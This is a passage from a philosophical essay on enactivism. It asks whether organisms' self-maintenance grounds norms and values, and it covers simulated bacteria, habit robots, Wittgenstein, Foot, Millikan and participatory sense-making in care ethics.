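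The simulated cells don't quite satisfy Di Paolo's definition either. It requires a system to distinguish between tendencies, but in selective stopping a cell's tumbling depends on how much catalyst it contains, not on whether the amount is rising or falling. A cell with little catalyst may therefore run straight out of a patch where it has just begun to recover. Egbert and colleagues report that adding a single reactant to the model's metabolism produced cells that climb gradients, which comes closer to meeting the definition.

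Enactivists also still have to address Adler's non-metabolisable attractants. Real *E. coli* swims toward these chemicals even though they are of no use to it. The simulated cells would ignore them, because the attractants wouldn't produce any catalyst.

### A boundary that comes from the cell's own chemistry

Barandiaran and Egbert noticed a gap between two kinds of model. In one, researchers decide in advance where a system's limits lie and study how it behaves to stay within them. In the other, the limits result from a simulated metabolism, but the system has no behaviour. Even when a model included both metabolism and behaviour, the boundary was usually something crude, such as the point at which a membrane bursts. A real cell generally loses its capacity to sustain itself well before it falls apart, so it may be alive but already dying.

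They built a model in which this intermediate condition has a definite location. Let *A* be the concentration of catalysts in a cell, standing for its whole metabolism, and *F* the concentration of food. The catalysts turn food into more catalyst, that reaction can also run backwards, and the catalysts decay. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the concentration of catalysts changes at the rate

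d*A*/d*t* = 0.5 *F* *A*² − 0.075 *A*³ − *A*.

The first term is catalyst production, the second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay. With *F* held at 1.4, if *A* is above about 1.76, production is high enough for the cell to settle at an *A* of about 7.57. If *A* is below 1.76, loss exceeds production and *A* falls to 0, which is death. The value 1.76 is the point at which production and loss balance, not a limit put into the model, and it shifts as the food supply changes. When *F* is below about 1.1, there is no such point, and the cell will die however much catalyst it starts with.

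Barandiaran and Egbert use these dynamics to divide the cell's living states into three regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it will die if they don't change but can still recover if they improve. In the *terminal* region, it will die even if they improve, for example because food can't pass through the membrane fast enough. "Precarious" is narrower here than in Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of autonomy, where it describes the processes of any living cell, even a thriving one.

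A precarious cell needs more food, and how much more depends on its state. For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in *F* that would return the cell to the viable region before it became terminal. They call the set of these increases the *normative field*, which is a more exact version of the invented cell's table of minutes. A cell with plenty of catalyst and slightly too little food needs only a gentle increase because it has time, while a cell that is low on both needs a steep one. Within the viable region the required increase is zero, so the model also has a neutral zone, which here comes from the chemistry and needn't be stipulated.

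Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim. They count behaviour as following the norm if its effect correlates positively with the normative field, so that it raises *F* when the cell needs *F* to rise. The simulated bacterium runs when it detects an increase in food and tumbles when it detects a decrease, with some random error in detection. Of three example cells that started at different distances from the food, one began in the precarious region, improved, swam the wrong way for a while, turned round, and survived after one more lapse. Barandiaran and Egbert can identify its detours as mistakes because the cell was then moving against the field. A model with an all-or-nothing boundary would treat the same detours as part of a successful life.

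Another of the cells started too far away. It eventually swam in the right direction, but too slowly, and it died. Barandiaran and Egbert still count the later part of its path as norm-following. An organism can do the right thing even when nothing it could do would save it, and they call the region where this happens *futile*. The *adaptive* region is the part of the precarious region from which swimming can still save the cell. Its extent depends on how fast the cell swims and how the food is distributed.

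Barandiaran and Egbert point out a weakness in their own model. The cell detects food in the water but not the state of its own metabolism. In this world more food is always better, so tracking food happens to be enough. If *F* became toxic above some level, the cell would keep swimming into higher concentrations. They write that a system like this can follow a norm "blindly", and suggest making the swimming depend on *A* as well, which is roughly what the 2010 model did with its catalyst. Metabolism governs behaviour in the 2010 model and fixes a graded norm in this one, but neither simulation combines the two.

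Barandiaran and Egbert also hold that a norm follows from the cell's organisation and isn't a mechanism inside the cell. The normative field consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and they think it makes no sense to say that these facts affect what the cell does. Whether such facts should be called norms at all is a separate question, and the philosopher Nathaniel Barrett doubts that persistence is the basic value. For Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, norms are only one of three conditions for agency, along with being an individual and being the source of one's interactions.

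### Smells and tracks

A hare that smells a fox runs away, even though the scent itself is harmless and the fox may be far off. Most of what animals respond to neither feeds nor injures them, but tends to occur with something that does. Such a feature is a proxy. If value came only from direct effects on metabolism, proxies should be neutral.

The invented cell illustrates how a proxy acquires meaning. Suppose that poor patches give off a chemical and rich patches don't. The nearest rich patch is 12 minutes away, and the journey uses 24 units. A cell that sets off only when its reserve drops below 20 dies about two minutes short of the food. Another cell, which has a receptor for the chemical, leaves as soon as it detects it, with a reserve of 40, and arrives with 16 units left. The chemical has no effect on either cell's metabolism. But for the cell with the receptor, it is something to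 get away from, because the cell uses it to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings, and its survival depends on how well that regulation works.

On this account, a proxy has meaning when an organism that can fail uses it to regulate itself, and the regulation has consequences for that organism. Correlation with food or danger isn't enough by itself. The smell of fox means nothing to a stone, even though it is just as well correlated with foxes when it drifts past one.

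Proxies are useful because they give advance warning. A cell that can detect a poison only through its metabolism must take in the poison to detect it. But a proxy can also mislead. If rich patches began to give off the inert chemical, the cell with the receptor would leave places where it could live. An enactivist can describe Adler's non-metabolisable attractants in the same way. Molecules that fit the receptor have usually been nourishing, and the cell uses the fit as a proxy for nourishment, but the experimenter has supplied a molecule that fits and does not nourish. The bacterium's attraction to this molecule would then be the kind of error that any creature relying on proxies must sometimes make.

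This reply relies heavily on natural selection. *E. coli* didn't acquire its receptors by finding out what nourished it. If nothing in the individual cell ever checks the proxy against its metabolism, the cell follows its norm as blindly as the one in Barandiaran and Egbert's model. The reply is more convincing for organisms that can revise their proxies, such as an animal that avoids a food after eating it and getting sick once. *A. brasilense* and the simulated cells of 2010 also do better than *E. coli* in this respect, because a chemical stops attracting them when it stops nourishing them.

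A cell can use both methods. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) compared simulated cells that responded only to their surroundings with cells that responded only to their own metabolism. He found that the basic form of each had limits as a way of staying alive, and that a simple switch between the two could be enough to combine them. In *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo describe metabolism's influence on behaviour as an on-the-spot evaluation of something new, such as a compound that activates a metabolic pathway the cell hasn't used before.

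### Habits that sustain themselves

The joke at lunch didn't threaten the metabolism of the woman who tidied her tray, and it would be far-fetched to treat her colleagues' laughter as a proxy for such a threat. If enactive value covered only metabolism and its proxies, it would leave out most of what matters to people, including almost everything in ordinary moral life.

"Horizons for the Enactive Mind" (2010), a chapter by Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hanne De Jaegher, therefore defines value more broadly, as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a self-sustaining, precarious network of processes that generates an identity. Metabolism is one such network, but others could also qualify. They contrast this with a "value system", a module in a brain or robot that scores outcomes against a criterion fixed in advance. Such a score has meaning only because of how evolution or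 an engineer has connected it to everything else. On their definition, value belongs to the relation between a situation and the whole network, so no single part of the system has to contain it.

Habit is the best-developed candidate for a network beyond metabolism. William James called animals "bundles of habit", and psychologists long regarded habit as central to mental life. Behaviourists later reduced it to the probability that a stimulus will trigger a response. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, return to the richer idea. They compare a habit to a trail across a field. People walk where the grass is thin, and their walking keeps it thin. If they stopped, the grass would grow back and the trail would disappear. Similarly, a habit is a pattern of sensing and moving that maintains the mechanism that produces it.

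Their simulated robot has a controller that records what the robot does. Each record, or node, contains a combination of sensor readings and motor settings, and how these were changing. When the robot is in a similar condition again, the nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before. They also pull it back toward conditions it has often been in. Each node's influence depends on its weight, which falls at a constant rate and rises when the robot passes close to the recorded condition. So a pattern of behaviour that the robot doesn't repeat gradually loses its influence.

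In a simple test, the robot could only move back and forth along a line with a light on it. For the first 20 time units, a separate program made it oscillate on one side of the light. When the controller took over, the robot kept oscillating at about the same speed and distance. The researchers then moved the robot, and it soon resumed its earlier oscillation.

The researchers next used a robot with two wheels and two light sensors in a square arena. For 100 units of time, they trained it to approach the light directly, approach it in a wiggling line, or avoid it. The controller then ran on its own, and every 50 units of time they moved the robot to a random position. The trained behaviour continued after the nodes created during training would have lost their influence without reinforcement. It lasted because it kept taking the robot back through the conditions that renewed those nodes.

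In a further experiment, the researchers didn't train the robot. They filled its controller with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks, and the robot still settled into repeated patterns. These patterns depended on its body and on regularities in the arena, not just on the random starting nodes.

The light doesn't power the robot in these simulations, but it affects whether a light-seeking habit can continue. If someone removed the light, the robot would no longer pass through the conditions that renew the habit's nodes, and the habit would fade unless something similar replaced the light. By the definition in "Horizons for the Enactive Mind", one could call the light good for the habit, or for the robot insofar as the habit is part of what the robot is.

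How much this establishes depends on which of Beer and Di Paolo's kinds of fragility the robot has. The nodes are fragile in something like the processual sense, because they lose their influence without the behaviour that they help to produce. The rules by which nodes decay and gain weight are not fragile at all, because they are part of the program, like the rules of the Game of Life. The robot's simulated wheels can turn whatever happens to its habits. It is also unclear whether the habit is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. The pull toward familiar conditions corrects some deviations, but it works the same way whether the habit is flourishing or about to disappear. The robot has a fairly robust self-maintaining pattern, but perhaps only the beginnings of regulation for the pattern's sake.

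A single habit also doesn't amount to much of an individual. In *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran propose that the relevant identity belongs to a network of habits and skills. Someone who cooks regularly has habits of chopping, tasting and cleaning up that help sustain one another. Chopping badly spoils the dish, and a cook who keeps spoiling dishes may stop cooking and lose the other skills too. Each activity has its own conditions of success, and the agent also has to get right how it affects the rest of the network.

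Their account of how such a network develops comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget. When an established way of acting meets an obstacle, the agent adjusts it or combines it with others until it works again. Piaget called this process equilibration. For example, a cook who moves to a kitchen with an unfamiliar stove burns food for a week before she adjusts to it. In the terms of the 2005 definition, she notices that an activity is failing and changes it before it breaks down. This looks much more like adaptivity than the robot's return to its old oscillation. The cook's way of life in the kitchen is at stake, though her metabolism may be unaffected.

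Norms of this kind can conflict with metabolic ones. A lighter, a coffee break and a group of friends outside the door are good for a smoker's habit because they help sustain it, but over the years the habit damages the lungs it depends on. The same conflict could arise in a solar-powered version of Egbert and Barandiaran's robot. If the robot had been trained to avoid light, its habit would maintain itself until the battery ran out.

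## Whether an organism's own good is a norm

A starving bacterium that swims toward food will usually outlive one that swims away. Enactivists and their critics agree about that and about most of the chemistry behind it, but they disagree about whether the surviving bacterium has done well by a standard of its own or only by one that observers apply.

### A circle has no direction

Villalobos and Ward suspect that the goals we see in an organism's behavior come from the observer. In *Living systems*, they compare the organism's sensing and moving to a circle, because each depends on the other. Unlike an arrow, a circle has no beginning and points nowhere. Thompson himself, following the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, holds that only an observer's choice makes either sensing or moving the start. Villalobos and Ward infer that the circle has no target either. In their view, we see a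 bacterium as heading for sugar because we observe it from the part of the circle that lies outside the cell. Similarly, a moving car is approaching or receding only relative to a place that somebody has picked.

Thompson also relies on the fact that a bacterium interacts with some features of its surroundings and not others. Villalobos and Ward reply that this is true of almost everything. A candle flame reacts with oxygen but not argon, and hot water dissolves material from tea leaves but not the bag. They also don't think self-determination sets organisms apart. Pressing a button on a tape recorder only triggers a response that the recorder's own mechanism determines. Maturana used machines of this kind to illustrate his view that every physical system responds according to its own structure.

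These arguments work against anyone who derives purpose from circular organisation alone. But Villalobos and Ward set aside adaptivity, from which later enactivists derive the direction of purpose. Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell recovers on one side of a threshold and dies on the other, regardless of the observer. The cell's processes form a circle, but that circle can be closer to or further from breaking. A flame also has a threshold, since it goes out when there is too little oxygen, but nothing in the flame corrects a shortage, and it draws in less air as it weakens.

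García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, thinks this is a general weakness of self-organising systems. They tend to use up the conditions they depend on, as a whirlpool in a bath helps the water drain away. He argues that purposes require an individual that can act on its own behalf and something that benefits from the action. In his view, theories based on closure and autonomy never identify the beneficiary. His alternative is to link several self-organising processes so that each holds back the others' tendency to run down. In a model by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, for example, a set of reactions makes the molecules of a shell, which closes around the catalysts before they use up their supplies.

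An enactivist can answer that the beneficiary is whatever individual would cease to exist if the regulation failed. This works well for a bacterium, but it gives two answers for a tadpole. As the tadpole turns into a frog, its tail cells destroy themselves, which is bad for the cells and good for the frog. Having two answers seems acceptable, since valence is always valence for some particular system, but it means we have to specify the system before we can say what is good for a living thing.

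A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for the word "purpose", since equations can describe regulation near a boundary. In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas replies by imagining God as a pure mathematician, who would see an organism as a changing collection of particles and miss that something was holding itself together. Jonas thinks we notice this because we are bodies that do the same. Thompson takes up this argument in *Mind in Life*. Di Paolo is more cautious. García-Valdecasas reports that Di Paolo uses Weber and Varela's appeals to experience to identify what needs explaining, but thinks the explanation should start in purely descriptive terms and only then arrive at purposes.

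On this approach, experience and science constrain each other. Our own experience suggests what to look for in other creatures, and biology can show that something we took to have it does not. A thunderstorm may seem angry, but we stop taking that impression seriously once we learn that nothing in the storm regulates it.

Villalobos and Ward have since called the reliance on Jonas anthropomorphic. One commentary, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, replies that the charge is ambiguous and could also be made against their own Maturana-based alternative. Another, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, argues that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically and, if anything, pay too little attention to human experience.

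Our own case makes it hard to hold that every purpose is a projection, because anyone who says that we project purposes onto bacteria for convenience has already described us as having a purpose. But it doesn't tell us how far purposes extend. We know purposiveness from the inside as conscious animals with nervous systems. A bacterium shares our metabolism but has no nerves, and what we recognise in ourselves might depend on them. For the bacterium, the argument therefore rests on adaptivity, which is enough to establish a difference between better and worse that no observer chose, but not to show that the bacterium wants anything.

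### The pupil who wrote 1004

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly with small numbers. When the teacher asks him to continue from 1000, he writes 1004. The teacher objects, and the pupil says he did the same thing as before, since he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", and so on.

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) use this pupil against the enactivists in *Enactivism, action and normativity*. His answer makes sense to him, fits every example he has seen, and does him no harm. If a response were right whenever it belonged to an individual's own way of making sense of things and left that individual stable, his answer would be right, but it is obviously wrong. They conclude, with Wittgenstein, that a norm requires a difference between what seems right and what is right, and that an isolated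 organism's dealings with its surroundings don't provide that difference.

Heras-Escribano and colleagues don't think a community has to watch over every act for a norm to apply. Someone can invent a card game, play it alone twice and forget it, and Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island. Others need only be able, in principle, to understand the rule and judge whether the person has followed it. The agent must also be able to realise that it has gone wrong, which is why they wouldn't hold a two-year-old who uses a swear word to any norm. People learn this from others, through training in shared practices that shows them that what seems correct sometimes isn't, and they can then correct themselves. A bacterium has had no such training, and Heras-Escribano and colleagues hold that when we describe it as searching for food, we are interpreting its behaviour rather than stating a fact,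 as we would if we gave the weight of an atom.

In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo also argue that dispositions can explain some living processes better than norms can. An example of a disposition is salt's tendency to dissolve in water, and salt doesn't get anything right by dissolving.

The title of that paper fairly summarizes the norm that self-production supplies, by which nothing is wrong with an organism until it dies. It describes adaptivity less well. When Barandiaran and Egbert's bacterium misreads the food around it, its internal state is the one that normally goes with rising food, even though the cell is moving closer to starvation. How things register with the organism therefore differs from how they are for it, and this difference doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. So an enactivist needn't accept that whatever an organism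 does is right by its own standards.

The pupil's mistake is different. Whether 1004 is correct depends on what people mean by "add 2", not on his metabolism, so his answer is wrong whether he is well fed or hungry. Heras-Escribano and colleagues make this point about skills in general. Counting may help keep a person alive, but that isn't what makes one way of counting correct. Enactivists who write as though every norm grew out of self-maintenance should concede this.

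The demand that an agent recognise its own errors is harder to assess. The bacterium doesn't meet it, because it never finds out that it swam the wrong way. But tying such recognition to social training seems to exclude too much. Most octopuses grow up without parents and live largely alone. Suppose one pulls at the lid of a jar, fails to open it, and then tries twisting. It has changed its approach because pulling didn't work. Heras-Escribano and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a woman called Mary keeps spilling milk from a carton until she tries holding it the other way up. They would say she can correct herself because she was earlier introduced to shared practices, but the octopus never was. They could reply that we merely interpret the octopus as correcting itself. But an octopus that kept pulling would behave differently, and that difference would be in the animal rather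 than in our interpretation.

Some authors look for norms in between, in activities that people share but don't govern by explicit rules. *Enactivism and Normativity* reviews several enactivist proposals, including participatory sense-making, in which meaning arises in an interaction that has its own dynamic. It gives gestures of appreciation and disapproval in aesthetic matters, which both Wittgenstein and the pragmatist John Dewey wrote about, as good examples. A tailor who shakes her head at a sleeve applies a standard, and her apprentice can learn it by watching her, even if neither can state it.

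"Norm" can mean a rule that makes a performance correct, or a condition an organism must meet to do well. An organism's own good is a norm in the second sense. A bacterium can fail to meet such a condition without knowing it, and an octopus can perhaps notice that it has failed, but neither is following a rule.

### Persistence and growth

In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch described natural selection as proscriptive. It discards whatever can't survive and reproduce, but it doesn't pick out the best of what remains. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that later enactivists never really abandoned this idea, although their language became richer. When they define their norm precisely, it excludes states that threaten an individual's viability and doesn't distinguish among the rest. Barrett doubts that such a norm could account for creativity or enjoyment.

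He also objects that, by Di Paolo's definition, what an organism does while safely inside its viability set doesn't seem to count as behaviour. And when an organism reorganises itself to escape a threat, on this account it aims only to restore itself, so any improvement is luck. Enactivists can't easily solve the problem by adding an ideal for organisms to live up to, because a norm imposed from outside would conflict with the organisms' autonomy.

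Barrett slightly overstates the case in claiming that viable states don't differ in value. If two cells are feeding safely in a rich patch, the one with the larger reserve could survive a longer famine. An enactivist could therefore rank safe states by how much would have to go wrong before they stopped being safe. But this ranks them only by safety. A cat is safer asleep in a cupboard than chasing leaves in the garden, but it isn't necessarily better off there.

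A more promising reply starts from the habits and other self-sustaining identities that organisms maintain besides their metabolism. For human beings, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, also suggest play, which they think develops a further level of self and the skill of changing what a situation means. They add that a system that helps set its own limits is still subject to them, and that its freedom consists in creating new ways to constrain what it does.

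This fits games rather well. Once a child pretends a banana is a telephone, she has to say goodbye before she can eat it. No adult gave her that rule and her survival doesn't depend on it, but she can break it and spoil the game. Barrett wanted to know how positive norms could be compatible with autonomy, and the game is at least one case of a norm that an agent makes for herself as she goes along.

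Growth is a harder case. Suppose a woman has a stable habit of playing the same three easy pieces on her cello every evening. Then she begins a suite that is too hard for her, and for months she plays it badly. If value is whatever helps an existing pattern continue, the suite looks bad for her, because it disrupts her habit and does nothing for her metabolism. An enactivist may reply that we have misdescribed the pattern, and that she is maintaining her life as someone who keeps learning music, and the suite is good for that.

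She may well see it that way herself. But then growth is part of the identity from the beginning, and the norm of persistence hasn't explained it. Also, if an identity is open-ended enough to survive becoming something quite different, little could threaten it, and the threat was what made things good or bad.

Piaget's idea of equilibration explains the improvement of the cook, who got better because an unfamiliar stove disrupted her cooking. The cellist met no obstacle until she looked for one. Barrett's objection that enactivists can explain improvement only as a lucky result of repair therefore holds for the cellist, but not for the cook.

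Spinoza's *Ethics* suggests one way to repair the account. Spinoza held that each thing strives to persevere in its being, but he defined joy as a passage to a greater power of acting, which is more than persevering. García-Valdecasas similarly describes the end of living systems as flourishing in the face of degradation, not just continued self-production. An enactivist could adopt this kind of view, but it would change the theory, because gaining power to act can reduce the chances of survival. A mountaineer, for example, greatly increases what she can do while shortening her life expectancy. Barrett concludes that enactivists may have to revise their basic concept of value.

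Habits and games explain why a broken string can ruin the cellist's evening, but not why the hard suite might be worth more to her than the easy pieces.

### From survival to reasons

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Similarly, we can grant that sugar keeps a bacterium alive and still ask why that is good.

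An enactivist can explain why something is good for a bacterium, since being good for something so simple consists in helping it continue. But the biology doesn't explain why it is good that the bacterium continues, or why anyone should help it. HeLa cells are an example. Doctors took the first ones from Henrietta Lacks's tumour in 1951, and laboratories have kept their descendants alive ever since. Each cell produces itself, regulates its own chemistry and can die, so nutrients are good for it in the enactive sense. The same was true of the tumour cells in Lacks's body, but nobody had any reason to feed them for their own sake.

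The fact that something would help an organism survive may not give even that organism a reason to pursue it. A woman who is dying in great pain may be sure that a drug would keep her metabolism going for another week and still wonder whether that week would be good for her.

Moore's argument isn't decisive. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. So goodness might turn out to be persistence, even though the question sounds open. But somebody would have to show this, and the HeLa cells make it look unlikely.

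Jonas tried to derive obligation from life in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that organisms have purposes and that a world with purposes is better than one without, so the existence of beings with purposes is good in itself. In his view, someone who has the power to protect or destroy such a good, and knows this, is responsible for it.

Jonas's main example is a newborn baby. He wrote that its mere breathing addresses an "ought" to the people around it, namely to take care of it, and that anyone who looks can see this. He meant that in this one case, a plain fact about what exists is also a demand. He recognized that people can ignore a baby, and he didn't think the obligation comes from their pity.

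Most people would agree that the baby's need obliges us. A tapeworm also maintains itself precariously and depends entirely on someone else's body, yet its host may take a pill to kill it without a second thought. If the baby's need obliges us and the tapeworm's doesn't, or hardly does, something besides self-maintenance must make the difference, perhaps that the baby can suffer, or that it is a child and somebody's child. Jonas's argument also depends mostly on his claim that purposes are better than no purposes. He offers this as self-evident, and studying metabolism won't persuade someone who doesn't find it so.

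Philippa Foot took a different approach in *Natural Goodness* (2001), arguing that we judge a living thing by how others of its kind live. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share but doesn't join the hunt. Human beings need to rely on one another's promises, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks them lightly. Ney, in *Bio-Constructivism*, says such views are attractive because they treat cruelty as a defect of character in the way that short sight is a defect of eyesight.

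Foot and the enactivists would judge the lazy wolf differently. It is well fed and runs no risks, so it is doing well by the enactivist standard of self-maintenance. Foot instead judges it by the life of its species. Her standard also goes beyond survival, because she held that human good is wider than that of plants and animals, and that a person who chooses not to have children isn't defective for that reason. Her account answers one of Barrett's worries, but only by giving up the idea that an individual's organisation sets its norms.

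In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), McDowell imagined a wolf that acquired reason. Even after learning that wolves need to cooperate in hunting, it could ask why it should join in when it might doze and still eat. Facts about wolves don't settle that question. Foot replied that acting well on reasons is itself part of being a good human being, so there is no neutral kind of reason that a person could demand before caring about promises. She may be right, but then an account of practical reason answers the sceptic, and facts about what a species needs supply only some of the material for that account.

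### A bacterium without ancestors

Many philosophers of biology instead think norms in nature come from evolutionary history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argues that a part's proper function is what earlier parts of its type did that explains why organisms went on reproducing them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why there are still hearts. Since the norm comes from history, it applies even to parts that never meet it. A deformed heart that has never pumped is still supposed to pump, and sperm are for fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them fail to do so.

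Millikan used the same idea to explain how an inner state can represent something truly or falsely. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin agree that selection explains what an organism's responses are directed at. A frog snaps at small dark moving things because its ancestors got flies that way. But Hutto and Myin deny that this history gives the frog a state that could be true or false, such as a belief that there is a fly in front of it. They think that kind of correctness arises only with shared human practices, a view close to that of Heras-Escribano and colleagues.

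The two accounts of natural norms usually agree, since parts that helped ancestors to survive tend to help their descendants too. But they disagree about a creature with no ancestors. In Donald Davidson's well-known example from 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and produces an exact copy of him by coincidence. Millikan had already discussed a similar accidental double. In a simpler case, molecules in a pond happen to form a perfect copy of a healthy *E. coli*, which swims up a sugar gradient and begins to feed.

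On Millikan's account, none of the copy's parts has a function, because the copy has no ancestors. If its receptors fail and it starves, nothing has malfunctioned. On the enactive account, the copy is precarious and adaptive from its first moment, so the sugar is already good for it and starving is already bad. The enactive account seems more plausible here, because it is odd to think that whether a starving cell is badly off depends on whether it had ancestors.

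If the ordinary cell and its copy are both given one of Adler's attractants, which fit the receptor but provide no food, both will swim toward it. Millikan can say that the ordinary cell's receptor has led it to something other than what the receptor is there to find. The enactivist can say that each cell is using up its reserves for nothing, but will find it harder to say that either receptor has made a mistake. The idea that the receptor treats a molecular fit as a sign of food depends on the receptor's past connection with food, which the copy lacks. If the copy divides and its descendants compete, their receptors will acquire functions over the generations, even if what the sugar does for each cell stays the same.

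Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Every part of this process may be working exactly as selection shaped it, even though the fish is bringing about its own death. A history of selection can therefore determine what a creature's parts are supposed to do even when those parts work against the creature. An enactivist who wants to say that the journey is good for the salmon would have to find some identity, other than its metabolism, that the journey sustains.

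One can accept both accounts, with selection supplying the functions of parts and self-maintenance supplying what is good or bad for the whole. But enactivism would then explain only some of the norms in nature. Selection histories don't require the selected thing to be precarious, and some philosophers might even count the training of a model as one. Like self-maintenance, a history of selection also leaves Moore's question open. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs he finds there, and biologists have a plausible explanation of how this helps him leave more offspring. If they are right, the killing may have a proper function, but we can still ask whether there is anything good about it.

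## From an organism's own good to the claims of others

Two hungry bacteria share a drop of water with a little sugar at one end. The sugar is good for both of them. If one cell gets there first and eats most of it, the other may starve. That would be bad for the starving cell, but nothing in the enactive account of value makes it bad for the cell that ate. The cell that ate may even benefit, since a dead neighbour no longer competes for food and its contents leak into the water.

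The wider identities that enactivists ascribe to people narrow this gap a little. Pescador Canales and Mojica (2022), in *Making us Autonomous*, describe a father whose identity as a father consists partly in talking to his children and providing for them. If they go hungry, he is failing as a father, which is part of who he is. But this explains why their hunger matters only by its effect on him, and it doesn't extend to children who aren't his. Enactivists still have to explain how a person's need can matter to someone else for that person's own sake, and how it can give that person a claim that holds even if nobody feels it.

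### Two people in a corridor

Two strangers, a woman and a man, walk toward each other in a corridor. She steps to her left to let him pass, but he steps to his right, so they are still face to face. Both correct themselves at the same moment and block each other again. Neither wants this, but their attempts to get past each other keep them both stuck until one happens to hesitate.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, argue that an interaction can take on a form of autonomy. When two people trying to pass each other keep stepping to the same side, each sidestep provokes the next, and the pattern would stop if either person left. Both people must also remain autonomous, because if one became a mere obstacle, there would be no interaction. What a sidestep means depends on both of them, since it lets the other person pass only if he doesn't make the matching move.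 De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making and conclude that theories of social understanding should not look to the individual alone.

Giving works similarly. Pescador Canales and Mojica take from Froese and Di Paolo the point that I can't complete the act of giving unless someone accepts. Other people therefore partly determine what I am doing, as well as helping or hindering projects I already have.

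However, the corridor is a poor model for ethics, because an interaction can sustain itself without being good for the people involved. The matching sidesteps keep the encounter going, but they are a nuisance to both people. Pescador Canales and Mojica also mention long relationships in which violence keeps recurring even though the partners don't intend it.

The requirement that both participants remain autonomous doesn't protect anyone either, because it only specifies what counts as an interaction. Someone who kills the other participant ends the interaction but doesn't break any of its rules.

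### Audrey and her carers

Colombetti and Torrance (2009), in *Emotion and ethics*, extend participatory sense-making to ethics. They think utilitarians, Kantians and virtue theorists concentrate too much on what a single agent should do or be, and they want to supplement these theories with an account of what happens between people. They start from the enactive view that all sense-making is affective, so any meeting between sense-makers involves feeling. Because feeling and ethics are closely linked, they conjecture that every interaction may also have an ethical dimension. Even strangers who meet in a corridor observe unspoken moral norms, because they don't shove each other aside or treat each other as attackers.

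Their main example comes from a handbook for carers by Perrin and May. Audrey lives in a care home, has fairly advanced dementia, and can say only a few phrases. At one meal, a care assistant spoons food into her mouth while looking out of the window, and Audrey's eyes move left and right, searching for a face. Later that day, an untrained newcomer pulls up a low stool, puts her face close to Audrey's, and gives her sips of tea. The two women beam at each other.

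Colombetti and Torrance think it would be superficial simply to blame the assistant and praise the newcomer. In the first scene, Audrey's search for contact and the assistant's avoidance of it reinforce each other, perhaps after many similar meals. In the second, Audrey and the newcomer produce the joy together. Colombetti and Torrance recommend focusing somewhat less on individual blame and praise and more on the interaction. People would then accept some responsibility for what they dislike in how others treat them, and give others some of the credit for their own good behaviour.

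Colombetti and Torrance's reading of the second scene is fairer to Audrey than one in which she passively receives kindness. But their step from feeling to ethics is weak. Métais and Villalobos (2020) point out in *Embodied ethics* that Colombetti and Torrance don't say what makes something ethical, or why emotion is indispensable to it.

The evidence Colombetti and Torrance cite doesn't fill this gap. In one experiment, people's facial muscles reacted to happy and sad faces shown for 30 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously. Newborns also become distressed when they hear other newborns cry, but not when they hear their own cries. Colombetti and Torrance admit they don't know how such automatic reactions relate to feeling connected to someone. And distress I catch from you is still my own, so I can relieve it by leaving the room.

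Colombetti and Torrance's account of envy raises a further problem. They describe an envious person as sensing someone else's pleasure in a possession, imagining it from his point of view, and being hostile to him. So she can be closely attuned to how things are for him and still wish him ill. They also describe Buddhist exercises in which practitioners learn to feel compassion for the wretched, then for themselves and a loved one, and eventually for people who are hostile to them. Nobody would need to practise this if taking up another person's perspective always brought concern for that person.

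Attunement also doesn't distinguish kindness from a good imitation. Suppose a man befriends a widow to get her savings. He looks at her when she talks, he remembers her sister's name, and they both enjoy the afternoons. The visits go very well if we judge them by the warmth that distinguished Audrey's two carers. We can explain what is wrong with them only by mentioning what he intends and what she stands to lose, and neither shows in how the visits go.

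The visitor is also a problem for anyone who wants to shift attention away from individuals. Van Grunsven's main objection to Colombetti and Torrance, in *Enactivism, second-person engagement and personal responsibility* (2018), is that this shift loses sight of personal responsibility. Pescador Canales and Mojica agree, and give rape and murder as cases in which any moral assessment must hold the aggressor responsible. The point applies to milder cases too. The assistant could have turned her head, whereas Audrey could do little except look for a face, so it would be absurd to hold Audrey partly responsible for that meal.

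Colombetti and Torrance don't deny that individuals are responsible, and their advice can lead us to look beyond the assistant. Perhaps a manager gave her eleven residents to feed in forty minutes. That would make the manager responsible too, but it wouldn't make the interaction responsible instead.

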